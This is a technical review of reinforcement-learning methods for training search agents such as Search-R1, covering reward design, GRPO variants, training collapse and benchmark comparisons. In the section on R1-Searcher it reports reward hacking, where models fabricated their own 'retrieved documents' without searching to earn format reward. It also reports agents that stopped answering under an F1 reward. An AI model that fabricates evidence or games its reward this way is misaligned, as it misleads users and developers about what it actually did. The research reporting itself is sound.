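| Rollout | What the model does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searches for the novel, then for Le Guin's education, and answers "Radcliffe College" | 1 | +1.22 |
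| B | Makes the same two searches but answers "Radcliffe" | 0 | −0.82 |
| C | Searches for the novel and guesses "Columbia University" | 0 | −0.82 |
| D | Doesn't search and recalls "Radcliffe College" from memory | 1 | +1.22 |
| E | Searches for the novel four times and never answers | 0 | −0.82 |

The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49. A success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49 = +1.22, and a failure has (0 − 0.4)/0.49 = −0.82.

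Every token the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. Training on rollout B makes its two good queries less likely because the final answer lacked the word "College". Training on rollout A makes the same queries more likely, so the effects partly cancel. Rollout D never searches but receives the same advantage as A. Each of its tokens is reinforced more strongly than A's, because Search-R1's version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout and D is the shortest. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) list this length effect among GRPO's biases in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*. But their agent did not clearly improve when they switched to a variant that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation.

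If all five rollouts earn the same reward, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, whether it succeeded five times or failed five times. This happens often with hard questions. If the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, about 9% of groups have five equal rewards, compared with 59% if it answers correctly 10% of the time. To avoid wasting rollouts, Wan and colleagues had the model attempt each candidate question 256 times before training. They kept questions from their easier sources if the model succeeded in 2.5% to 50% of attempts, and questions from a harder source if it succeeded in 2.5% to 10%.

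Results differ on which algorithm is best. In Jin and colleagues' tests, PPO averaged 0.431 on the Qwen2.5-7B base model, compared with 0.350 for GRPO, but GRPO was about one point ahead on the other three models. GRPO also learned faster, though its reward sometimes collapsed late in training. On the 7B base model, GRPO's average fell as the number of rollouts per question increased, from 0.410 with one to 0.363 with three and 0.350 with five. With only one rollout, GRPO has no others to compare it with and becomes REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the reward directly.

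REINFORCE also did well in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, February 2026), which varied Search-R1's prompt, reward and algorithm separately. On Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE averaged 0.437, GRPO 0.433 and PPO 0.422. REINFORCE used 1.35 searches per question, compared with PPO's 1.97. Song and colleagues found almost no difference in average accuracy between GRPO and a REINFORCE variant. Wan and colleagues got better results from RLOO, another relative of REINFORCE, than from GRPO. They credit RLOO's use of fresh rollouts from the current model, whereas their GRPO runs reused rollouts from slightly older versions. Apart from the 7B base model in Jin and colleagues' tests, the gaps between final averages were mostly small, so stability is a good reason to choose one algorithm over another.

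### Scoring the final answer

Exact match is hard to exploit, but its strictness means that a nearly right answer earns nothing. Many developers use token F1 instead, which gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

If the reference is "Radcliffe College", the answer "Radcliffe" now scores 2 × 1/(1 + 2) = 0.67, but the wrong answer "Columbia College" scores 0.5. Wan and colleagues found similar scoring errors in their agents' results. "June 16, 1909" scored 0.67 when the correct date was June 16, 1911, while "56,000" scored zero because the reference omitted the comma.

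Two studies of Qwen2.5-7B reached opposite conclusions about whether F1 or exact match makes the better reward. Song and colleagues trained an agent with each and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. The F1 agent averaged 60.6% over three question sets, and the exact-match agent averaged 39.7%. A third agent, rewarded whenever its answer contained the reference, averaged 59.5% but often padded its answers with extra information. Xu and colleagues found that exact match worked better, averaging 0.422 against 0.391 for F1. Their exact-match agent even had the higher F1 score.

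Xu and colleagues traced the problem to answer avoidance. During training, the F1 agent increasingly gave no answer, although the answers it did give stayed about as accurate as before. A missing answer and a wrong one both earned zero, so the reward did not push the agent back towards answering. They then subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searched and 0.1 if it never answered. With these penalties, the F1 agent's average rose to 0.429, slightly above the exact-match agent's.

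Differences in the rest of the reward may explain the disagreement. Song and colleagues subtracted 2 for a badly formatted response, which penalised leaving out the answer. Xu and colleagues used a plain F1 reward with no such penalty. In their exact-match runs, Song and colleagues also gave −1 for a wrong answer, where Search-R1 gives 0. The experiments therefore compared whole reward schemes, not just two ways of scoring text.

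Another option is to have a language model judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. Wan and colleagues used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to reward an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the agent clearly outperformed an otherwise identical one trained with F1. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, graded the final tests, and the two judges agreed on 97.62% of 1,176 answers. Some of the gain may come from training the agent to nearly the same standard as the test. But rewards from GPT-5-Nano, an inexpensive OpenAI model, worked about as well. The result therefore doesn't depend on using two judges from Google, and a cheap judge seems to be enough for short factual answers.

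### R1-Searcher's two stages

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for searching well only if the model searches during training. When Song and colleagues rewarded a Llama model for its answers from the start, it answered directly and never searched. R1-Searcher therefore begins with a short stage that teaches the model to use the search engine.

In this stage, the model earns 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for following the required format. The answer doesn't affect the reward. Song and colleagues used only 350 questions for it. They then removed the reward for searching and trained on about 8,100 more questions with

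reward = F1 of the answer + format score,

where the format score is 0 for a correct format and −2 for an incorrect one. A perfect answer in the wrong format therefore earns −1, less than a wrong answer in the right format.

Song and colleagues tightened their format rules as they discovered how models exploited them. Some models wrote their own "retrieved documents" between the document markers without sending a query, so the researchers forbade documents that didn't follow a search. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developer didn't intend. Jin and colleagues gave no reward for format because their models already followed the format well, and Wan and colleagues found that a small format bonus made almost no difference. The need for these rules seems to depend on the starting model and on the rest of the reward.

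### Rewarding single steps

Process rewards are meant to distinguish good searches from bad ones within a rollout. Three methods compute these rewards without human labels or a stronger model to grade the steps.

GiGPO, introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), finds points where different rollouts reached the same state. Rollouts A, B and C above all retrieved the passage on the novel in their first search. GiGPO compares what each did next and adds the result, with a chosen weight, to the ordinary GRPO advantage. It was originally designed for household and shopping simulations, where identical states are easy to recognise. In search, two rollouts may word their queries differently and receive different passages, so Zhao and colleagues match states by the similarity of their text. If no states match, GiGPO is the same as GRPO.

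IGPO, from *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), rewards each search for making the correct answer more likely. After every turn, the software computes the probability that the model would write the reference answer given everything collected so far. The reward is

r_t = log P(answer after turn t) − log P(answer after turn t − 1).

Suppose the probability of "Radcliffe College" is 0.02 at the start, 0.05 after the passage on the novel and 0.60 after Le Guin's biography. The two searches receive rewards of log(0.05/0.02) = 0.92 and log(0.60/0.05) = 2.48. The final answer receives a separate F1 reward. Even if every rollout in a group ends with the same wrong answer, the searches can receive different rewards, which addresses what Wang and colleagues call "advantage collapse".

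The measure depends on the model's own probabilities, which change during training. *CIGPO* (2026) computes them with a frozen copy of the model so the standard stays fixed. *TIPS* (Xie and colleagues, 2026) also rewards individual turns for the information they add. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its average exact match was 11.8% higher than PPO's.

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces Tree-GRPO, which generates a few complete rollouts, picks random points within them and generates new continuations from those points. Each original rollout and its branches form a tree. If one branch searches for Le Guin's education after finding the passage on the novel, and another guesses "Columbia University", the difference in reward reflects what happened after the split. The shared beginning receives a positive advantage from one branch and a negative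 one from the other, and these largely cancel. Tree-GRPO combines this comparison within each tree with a comparison across all the rollouts for the question.

Rollouts that share a beginning also need fewer searches. A new branch uses on average about half the budget of a full rollout, so two full rollouts with one branch each provide four rollouts for the budget of three. With Qwen2.5-3B, Tree-GRPO outperformed training on separate rollouts while using a quarter of the rollout budget.

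### Comparisons under equal conditions

Developers usually test these methods with their own data, documents and settings, but in May 2026 Zhao and colleagues compared them under shared conditions. They used GRPO to train every agent on the same 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and allowed four search turns. They also added missing documents to the Wikipedia copy. The scores below are exact-match percentages averaged over five question sets. "Hermes" is a tool-calling format that Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already use, while the other format uses Search-R1's markers.

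| Model and format | Answer reward only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | **49.49** | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | **45.20** | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.40 | **45.44** | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | **41.26** |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, Search-R1 | **45.52** | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

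Rewarding only the answer gave the best average in three of the five settings, though it came last with Qwen3-8B and Search-R1's markers. IGPO's scores varied most, nearly matching the best in one setting but falling to 29.70 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this model's answer probabilities are too unreliable to measure what a search has contributed.

Small differences in the table deserve caution, because other training choices changed the scores as much. Switching from Search-R1's markers to the Hermes format raised the score of the answer-only agent built on Qwen3-8B by seven points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1's markers, doubling the batch from 32 to 64 questions raised the answer-only agent's score from 39.60 to 44.93 and lowered Tree-GRPO's from 41.26 to 38.25, so the answer-only agent scored best in that setting too. Process rewards also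 changed how the agents searched and may still help, but this comparison gives little reason to expect them to improve accuracy by default.

Xu and colleagues also found that Search-R1 did better without its prompt's requirement to write out reasoning before every action. Removing the requirement raised average exact match from 0.403 to 0.422 with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.289 to 0.297 with Qwen2.5-3B. Combining the shorter prompt with REINFORCE and the penalised F1 reward raised the averages to 0.442 and 0.331. The 0.403 baseline is from Xu and colleagues' own reproduction of Search-R1, whereas Jin and colleagues reported 0.431. With the 7B model, the combined changes therefore gain 3.9 points over the reproduction but only 1.1 over the original result.

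### What a reward for the answer leaves open

Zhao and colleagues found that agents often earned the reward on questions whose evidence was incomplete. For 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions, the 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked some of the documents that annotators had marked as evidence. An agent trained with Search-R1's reward still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once.

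For 831 of these questions, every rollout was correct, so the rewards were equal and had no effect on training. The other 866, almost a tenth of the training set, had both right and wrong answers and did change the weights. Some of the correct answers may have come from other passages that contained the same fact. Zhao and colleagues think that many were guesses from memory, in which case training reinforced whatever searches came before a lucky guess.

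The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent used the evidence it found. An agent can retrieve Le Guin's biography, ignore it, answer from memory and still get full reward. Another agent can make the same search but misread the passage and get zero, so training penalises a good query. IGPO gives some credit for finding useful text, but it doesn't check that the final answer came from that text.

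Exact match also gives the model no reason to decline to answer. "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. Guessing is therefore at least as good as abstaining, even when every search has failed. To make abstaining worthwhile, a developer has to score it above a wrong answer.

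## Why training runs collapse

In a training collapse, the reward rises for dozens or hundreds of steps, then falls sharply and doesn't recover. In Jin and colleagues' tests of Search-R1, GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question, learned faster than PPO because PPO's critic first has to learn to make useful predictions. But after many steps, GRPO's reward collapsed while PPO's stayed stable.

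In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, and all four collapsed within 300 steps. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that a collapsing model first mixes ordinary words with stray symbols and fragments of code, then repeats the same item endlessly. In one example, the model wrote a sensible sentence about the submarine *Nautilus*, then repeatedly wrote the marker that opens its reasoning. Other collapsed agents still write readable text but almost stop searching.

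### Successful attempts become less likely

GRPO should make the tokens in a successful rollout more likely. Deng and colleagues found that it often fails to do so, or even makes them less likely, a failure they call lazy likelihood displacement.

The problem starts when successful and failed rollouts contain similar text. In the invented group of attempts at the question about *The Dispossessed*, rollouts A and B make the same two searches but only A earns a reward, so training on A makes those queries more likely and training on B makes them less likely.

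These effects don't always cancel, because training corrects unlikely tokens more strongly. If the model gave a token probability *p*, the direct change to that token's score is proportional to its advantage times (1 − *p*). The factor (1 − *p*) is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.8 for one with probability 0.2. A failed rollout full of unlikely tokens can therefore outweigh a successful one. Because the model represents similar text in similar ways, correcting the failed rollout also lowers the probability of similar text in the successful one. The corrections grow as the model's text becomes less likely, a cycle Deng and colleagues call a "death spiral".

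In one run, the probability the model assigned to successful rollouts was flat at first, then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward was still rising. It then dropped sharply, and the gradients became extremely large. Rollout length and the frequency of valid searches barely changed before the collapse, so longer rollouts don't explain it.

Deng and colleagues also measured the effect of single GRPO updates on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using questions that had both successful and failed rollouts. For each question, they restored the same starting weights, made one update and measured the probability of the successful rollouts again. Between steps 120 and 140, this probability fell for more than half of the questions. By step 140, about 60% of failed rollouts began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a successful one, so updates could penalise a lot of text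 that the failed and successful rollouts shared.

Their fix, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes a query or answer less likely in a rollout that did at least as well as its group's average. It applies only to the tokens whose probability fell:

penalty = sum of max(0, log π_old − log π_new).

With a weight of 0.01, the penalty delayed collapse only from about step 200 to step 220. With a weight of 0.2, training remained stable. Average exact match on the Qwen2.5-7B base model was 0.480, compared with 0.350 for Search-R1 with GRPO. But the 0.350 was Jin and colleagues' published score, and Deng and colleagues also lowered the turn limit from four to three. Other Search-R1 runs on Qwen2.5-7B reached about 0.43, so the gain over a stable run is probably closer to 5 points than to 13.

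LLDS can also preserve a model's poor search behaviour. The Qwen2.5-3B base model tended to search only once, and LLDS raised its average only to 0.360. Deng and colleagues then weakened the penalty on answer tokens to discourage early answers, which raised the average to 0.440.

### Penalties outweigh rewards

Wu and colleagues also examined good searches in failed rollouts. They counted a search as probably correct if every document it returned had also appeared in a successful rollout on the same question. By this measure, 43.97% of the search steps that GRPO penalised when training Qwen2.5-7B were probably correct. They checked 100 of these steps by hand and judged 89 helpful. This method can still count a useless search as probably correct if the model made the same search in a successful rollout but answered from memory.

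Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse itself to an excess of negative advantages. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero across its rollouts, but they don't have to balance at each step. In the *Dispossessed* group, only the failed rollout E makes a third search, so every token in a third search has a negative advantage. Wu and colleagues found that negative advantages dominated for almost the whole run, especially in final answers.

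A negative advantage makes the text the model wrote less likely without indicating what it should write instead. Positive advantages make particular successful text more likely. If the positive advantages are too weak, the model spreads its probability over more and more tokens, including nonsense, and its entropy (a measure of that spread) rises. Later, the probability concentrates on a few common tokens and the model starts repeating itself, so entropy falls even though the text is getting worse.

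To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with the positive advantages strengthened by different amounts. Training worked best when the positive and negative advantages were equal in total size. When the positive advantages were weaker, the model's language degraded and training collapsed. Stronger ones kept training stable but limited the reward.

Their fix, CalibAdv, makes three changes:

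- It multiplies the negative advantage of each search by 1 − *c*, where *c* is the share of its documents that successful rollouts also retrieved. Repeated searches don't qualify for this reduction.
- It increases the positive advantages of final answers until they match the negative ones in total size.
- The software writes the marker that opens the model's reasoning, so training no longer sends conflicting signals about a marker that every rollout contains.

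For rollout B, *c* is 1 for both searches, so only the answer "Radcliffe" is still penalised.

Wu and colleagues compared CalibAdv with LLDS and with SimpleTIR, which discards rollouts containing a turn with neither a search nor an answer. All runs used the same training data and retriever. The table gives average token F1 over seven question sets and the step at which each run collapsed. A run counted as collapsed if its reward stayed below 80% of its peak for five consecutive steps.

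| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (205 steps) | Qwen2.5-3B (410 steps) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (205 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 with GRPO | 49.15, step 58 | 49.64, step 292 | 44.75, step 40 |
| SimpleTIR | 49.55, step 65 | 48.88, step 310 | 46.20, step 54 |
| LLDS | 54.70, no collapse | no usable model | 49.52, no collapse |
| CalibAdv | **56.70**, no collapse | **52.26**, no collapse | **51.34**, no collapse |

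For the collapsed runs, the scores come from the last model saved before the collapse, so some of CalibAdv's advantage comes from longer useful training. Having the software write the reasoning marker was alone enough for Qwen2.5-7B to finish the run, and raised the average from 49.15 to 52.63. Reducing the penalties on good searches raised it to 56.25. Rebalancing the final answers added less than half a point but reduced the share of nearly nonsensical outputs from 6.66% to zero.

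Wu and colleagues think LLDS failed on Qwen2.5-3B because it restricted exploration too much. Deng and colleagues trained that model successfully with different data and settings, so the failure isn't inevitable. CalibAdv can't identify good searches when no rollout in the group succeeds, which was the case for about 25% to 30% of groups for most of the run. Using the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge the searches instead took 67% more time and three times as many GPUs, but the average was almost the same, at 56.74.

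A run can also avoid collapse by searching very little. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from similar states, stayed stable in the same tests with Qwen2.5-7B, but it averaged 1.28 searches per question and scored 47.79, lower than Search-R1 scored before it collapsed.

### The model drifts away from its training data

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. After the first update, the model differs from the one that produced the rollouts. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference can grow until the model stops learning from its successes.

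GRPO's objective includes a probability ratio, ρ, which drops below 1 when a token becomes less likely. For a token in a successful rollout, the strength of the correction is proportional to ρ times the advantage, so if ρ falls to 0.01, the correction is only 1% as strong as it was when ρ was 1. GRPO's clip doesn't prevent this, because for successful tokens it limits only increases in probability. A good query that has become very unlikely is therefore hard to recover.

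In Li and colleagues' GRPO run, the ratios stayed near 1 at first and then fell sharply, and the reward declined as the ratios became unstable. This timing fits the explanation but doesn't show that the drift came first. They also argue mathematically that search makes the drift worse, but they assume that the tokens used for searching are especially sensitive to changes in the model.

The proposed fix, SAPO, adds 0.1 × log ρ to the objective for tokens in successful rollouts that have become less likely, where ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The correction from this term doesn't shrink as ρ falls. For a token with an advantage of 1.22 and a ρ of 0.01, it raises the total correction from about 0.012 to 0.112.

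In the headline result for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, SAPO raises average exact match from 0.336 to 0.442, but the 0.336 is again Jin and colleagues' published score. When Li and colleagues trained the model with and without SAPO for 300 steps, the average rose from 0.388 to 0.429, a gain of 4.1 points instead of 10.6. Applying the penalty to every token raised the average to only 0.398, so most of the gain came from choosing where to apply it. SAPO requires a tiny code change but adds a threshold to tune. Thresholds from 0.6 to 1.2 gave validation scores between 0.418 and 0.442.

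### Reasoning hardens into a template

An agent can also lose its connection to the question while still writing fluently. *RAGEN-2* (2026) calls this template collapse and describes it with a standard identity from information theory:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

Here *X* is the input and *Z* is the model's reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, and H(Z | X) measures how much it varies when the input stays the same. In template collapse, the mutual information falls while H(Z | X) remains high. A search agent might find many ways to write "I should identify the main subject and check the details" without mentioning anything specific to the question. A developer who monitors only entropy would miss the collapse.

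In the *RAGEN-2* experiments, mutual information fell before task success did, which makes it a useful early warning, although the order alone doesn't prove that templates cause the later failures. Reasoning also grew shorter in all eight test environments. *RAGEN-2* proposes filtering the training data as a remedy, and in runs without the filter, mutual information fell early.

### Varied data and fresh rollouts

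Zhao and colleagues tested whether more varied training data prevents collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for about 700 steps on 9,000 questions repeated five times, 15,000 repeated three times or 45,000 used once. On each of the two smaller sets, at least one of their four training methods collapsed in the second half of the run. On the 45,000 questions, training was smoother for GiGPO and for the agent rewarded only for its answers.

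More varied data didn't consistently raise the best scores of the answer-only agent or GiGPO. The answer-only agent's best model averaged 46.27% exact match with 9,000 questions, 45.21% with 15,000 and 43.34% with 45,000. GiGPO scored 43.36%, 42.26% and 44.09% on the same sets. Zhao and colleagues describe the best scores as comparable across all three sets, but IGPO, which rewards each search for making the correct answer more likely, scored 14.58% with 9,000 questions and 38.63% with 45,000.

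Performance usually peaked in the first half of training and then declined. Saving models regularly and choosing the one that does best on separate validation questions is therefore a low-effort precaution, but it doesn't help if a run fails before the model learns anything useful.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied how old the rollouts were when the model trained on them. They collected rollouts for between 32 and 512 questions at a time and used 16 questions per update, so the model was updated between 2 and 32 times before it generated new rollouts. With 512 questions, the last update used rollouts from a version of the model from 31 updates earlier.

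With Qwen3-8B, moving from the smallest batch to the largest lowered the answer-only agent's average from 49.49% to 43.07% and IGPO's from 49.12% to 39.69%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the answer-only agent scored 39.60% with the smallest batch and 39.50% with the largest, and none of the methods declined steadily as batches grew. Stale rollouts can therefore lower scores considerably, as the drift explanation would suggest, but the effect depends on the model. A lower final score doesn't necessarily mean that the training run collapsed.

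### Instability with longer search budgets

Training methods that are stable when an agent can make only a few searches may fail when the limit is much higher. In *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) retrained several earlier agents on Qwen2.5-7B with up to 32 turns. A third of the 45,000 training questions required long chains of searches.

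Two of the agents became unstable. AutoRefine, which has the model summarise the evidence after each search, improved until the middle of training, then declined sharply and ended up averaging less than one search per question. ReSeek, which has the model judge its progress as it searches, kept searching heavily, but its validation score fell towards zero late in training. Lee and colleagues blame the extra text that both methods add at every turn. They attribute AutoRefine's failure to lazy likelihood displacement, though its low search count alone doesn't establish that cause. Search-R1's scores fluctuated under the same 32-turn limit but generally improved, so that limit doesn't always cause collapse.

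SARL moves the model's review of its search out of the main rollout. During training, the model finishes an attempt, checks in a separate context whether it looked for everything the question required, and continues searching if it finds a gap. The reward depends partly on whether the review leads to a correct answer. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary GRPO's average validation score fell from 52.3 at step 100 to 44.4 at step 300, while SARL's rose from 51.2 to 54.3.

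The content of the review matters. When Lee and colleagues replaced the review with random verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 46.6 at step 200 to 41.2 at the end of training, compared with 55.5 for SARL. SARL also became unstable when the reward for useful reviews was too small, and its score dropped from a best of 55.5 to 42.6. Training SARL took 51.3 hours, compared with 22.1 for Search-R1 on the same software, mainly because SARL's rollouts were longer. The trained agent doesn't need the review when it answers new questions.

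### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Lazy likelihood displacement, unbalanced advantages and policy drift can all occur in the same run. All three explanations start with GRPO giving every token in a rollout the same advantage, which penalises good searches that precede a wrong answer. PPO's critic can give those searches a different advantage from the answer, which plausibly explains why PPO is more stable. Deng and colleagues argue that some earlier explanations, such as numerical mismatches between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them, don't account for this difference in stability.

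Deng and colleagues observed that gradients then explode, while Li and colleagues argue that they vanish and learning stops. Both could happen, but to different tokens. When a token from a successful rollout becomes very unlikely, its small ρ weakens the correction. When a token from a failed rollout becomes more likely, its ρ grows and the clip doesn't limit the penalty, which can become very large.

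Template collapse is harder to reconcile with the other failures. In *RAGEN-2*, reasoning became shorter but stayed fluent, whereas Deng and colleagues found that response lengths were almost constant before the text broke down. These may be separate failures, so a fix for one may not prevent the other. Developers who want an early warning therefore need to track both the probability the model assigns to successful rollouts and how strongly its reasoning depends on the question, since either can deteriorate while the reward still looks good.

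## Accuracy on questions from unseen datasets

In March 2025, Jin and colleagues compared Search-R1 with baselines on the two datasets it was trained on, NQ and HotpotQA, and on five others whose questions it had not seen. The baselines that searched used the same corpus and retriever (E5) as Search-R1 and also retrieved three passages per search. Later papers usually measure their progress against this comparison.

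### Search-R1 against its baselines

Three of the baselines search without being trained to. RAG is a pipeline that searches once, while IRCoT and Search-o1 are prompted search loops. Four others don't search. Direct inference prompts the model for an answer, and chain-of-thought prompts it to reason first. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on reference answers, and the method labelled R1 applies reinforcement learning to the same training questions without a search engine. The table gives exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-7B, listing the two training sets first.

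| Method | NQ | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | PopQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 0.048 | 0.092 | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.232 | 0.106 |
| Direct inference | 0.134 | 0.183 | 0.408 | 0.140 | 0.250 | 0.031 | 0.120 | 0.181 |
| Search-o1 | 0.151 | 0.187 | 0.443 | 0.131 | 0.176 | 0.058 | 0.296 | 0.206 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.318 | 0.217 | 0.354 | 0.121 | 0.259 | 0.066 | 0.112 | 0.207 |
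| IRCoT | 0.224 | 0.133 | 0.478 | 0.301 | 0.149 | 0.072 | 0.224 | 0.239 |
| R1, base model | 0.297 | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.202 | 0.273 | 0.083 | 0.296 | 0.276 |
| RAG | 0.349 | 0.299 | 0.585 | 0.392 | 0.235 | 0.058 | 0.208 | 0.304 |
| Search-R1, instruct model | 0.393 | 0.370 | 0.610 | 0.397 | **0.414** | 0.146 | 0.368 | 0.385 |
| Search-R1, base model | **0.480** | **0.433** | **0.638** | **0.457** | 0.382 | **0.196** | **0.432** | **0.431** |

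Both prompted loops did worse on average than RAG, which searches once. The same was true with the 3B model, but with Qwen2.5-14B, Search-o1 averaged 0.310 and RAG 0.281. Prompting a model to search repeatedly seems to improve on a single search only when the model is capable enough.

The next table shows average results for the two training sets and the five unseen sets separately, to show how far the gains carry over. Each cell gives Search-R1's gain over RAG in percentage points, followed by the two averages.

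| Qwen2.5 model | Two training sets | Five unseen sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | +4.4 (0.302 to 0.345) | +3.0 (0.257 to 0.286) |
| 3B instruct | +3.1 (0.302 to 0.333) | +6.5 (0.257 to 0.322) |
| 7B base | +13.3 (0.324 to 0.457) | +12.5 (0.296 to 0.421) |
| 7B instruct | +5.8 (0.324 to 0.382) | +9.1 (0.296 to 0.387) |
| 14B base | +17.4 (0.303 to 0.477) | +20.6 (0.273 to 0.479) |
| 14B instruct | +12.7 (0.303 to 0.430) | +16.1 (0.273 to 0.434) |

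The 7B base model's gain is nearly the same on the training datasets as on the unseen ones, so Search-R1 learned more than patterns specific to its two training sets. The gains match partly by chance, because the two groups contain different mixtures of single-hop and multi-hop questions. On single-hop questions, the model gained 13.1 points on NQ, which it had trained on, but less than half that on the unseen sets (5.3 on TriviaQA and 6.5 on PopQA). On multi-hop questions, the improvement carried over in full, with gains of 13.4 points on HotpotQA, the other training set, and an average of 17.0 on the three unseen sets. Some of what the model learned from NQ may be specific to that dataset, such as the typical length of its reference answers.

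The smallest base model, at 3B parameters, learned much less. It scored 0.049 on MuSiQue, compared with 0.047 for RAG. On Bamboogle, it scored 0.088 and RAG 0.080, a difference of one question. The 3B instruct model did better, with 0.103 on MuSiQue and 0.264 on Bamboogle, but it scored slightly below RAG on NQ and PopQA and tied with it on TriviaQA. All of its average gain over RAG came from multi-hop questions.

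The choice between base and instruct models also explains why versions of the paper give different headline percentages. The current version reports a 41% improvement over RAG for the 7B model, which compares the base model's 0.431 with RAG's 0.304. For the 3B model, it reports 20%, which compares the instruct model's 0.325 with RAG's 0.270. Using the 7B instruct model and the 3B base model instead would give 27% and 12%. An early version reported 26% for the 7B model, which fits the instruct model's 0.385. All of these percentages are relative, and the 41% improvement equals 12.7 percentage points.

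### Weak points in the comparison

Search-R1 had trained on hundreds of thousands of attempts at short factual questions, whereas the model in the RAG pipeline had no training for the test. Jin and colleagues used instruct models for RAG and the prompted loops because base models didn't follow the instructions. The 41% is therefore the difference between a base model with this training and an instruct model without it, and includes the effect of everything the training taught, from writing queries to answering in two words instead of a sentence.

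Exact match can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. Lee and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions from NQ without retrieval, and 5.1% of its answers matched a reference exactly, while GPT-4.1, as judge, accepted 25.1% as correct. If the untrained RAG model loses as many points to wording, training that only taught it the expected answer format would raise its score without improving its searches.

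Their other results don't settle how much this matters for RAG. The judge's published RAG scores seem to contain an error, since the judge accepted only 11.4% of the answers on TriviaQA although 40.4% matched the reference answers exactly. Lee and colleagues' own run of Search-R1 beat RAG by an average of 16.2 points in exact match and 16.0 in token F1 across the seven datasets. F1 gives credit for partial matches, so small differences in wording don't explain the lead. But F1 also penalises long answers, so style could still have a larger effect.

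The R1 baseline better shows what reward training can do without search. Direct inference with the 7B instruct model averaged 0.181, and reinforcement learning without a search engine raised that to 0.271. This 9.0-point gain is larger than the Search-R1 instruct model's 8.1-point gain over RAG. The two gains could overlap, since a model that reads the answer in a passage has less need to recall it. Still, the first gain is large enough that better searching may not explain all of the second.

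A fair control would give a RAG model one search, train it with the same questions and reward as the agent, and test it on the same seven datasets. Jin and colleagues didn't include this control. It is also missing from the main comparisons by Lee and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, and from the two late-2026 papers whose results appear below. The published averages therefore show that a trained agent beats an untrained pipeline, but not how much of the lead depends on using an agent rather than on training.

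*s3* (2025) comes closer to isolating the search. It trains an agent with a reward called Gain Beyond RAG:

reward = accuracy with the agent's documents − accuracy with the top results for the original question.

The same answering model reads both sets of documents, so the agent can earn the reward only by finding better ones. Training uses only questions that the one-search pipeline gets wrong. This setup separates searching from answering during training, though it doesn't measure how well a trained RAG reader would do. To find out which skills produce the gain, *CO-GRAFT* (2026) divides the agent's work into roles and tests 16 ways of assigning them.

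RAG also received only three passages, while Search-R1 could receive up to nine because it could search three times before answering with its fourth action. Jin and colleagues left out RAG systems with strong retrievers and elaborate reranking, arguing that these often depend on task-specific engineering. That is a reasonable choice for studying a general method, but it means that the 41% is a lead over basic RAG.

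Even the scores of basic baselines vary widely between papers. In Lee and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-7B, IRCoT averaged 0.280 in exact match and RAG 0.212, whereas RAG scored higher than IRCoT in the 2025 table. Lee and colleagues used the base model for both methods and samples of 1,000 questions from the larger datasets. A method's lead over RAG can therefore change by several points depending on how researchers set up the baseline.

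### Training questions without evidence

Zhao and colleagues found that the shared 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacks 295,331 of the documents that annotators had marked as evidence for the training and validation questions of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. As a result, 3,321 of the 9,000 questions they used for training were missing some of their evidence. The answer-only agent still got 1,697 of these right at least once. For 866 of them it gave both right and wrong answers, so training could reinforce lucky guesses. The same was true of 890 questions for GiGPO, 859 for Tree-GRPO and 698 for IGPO.

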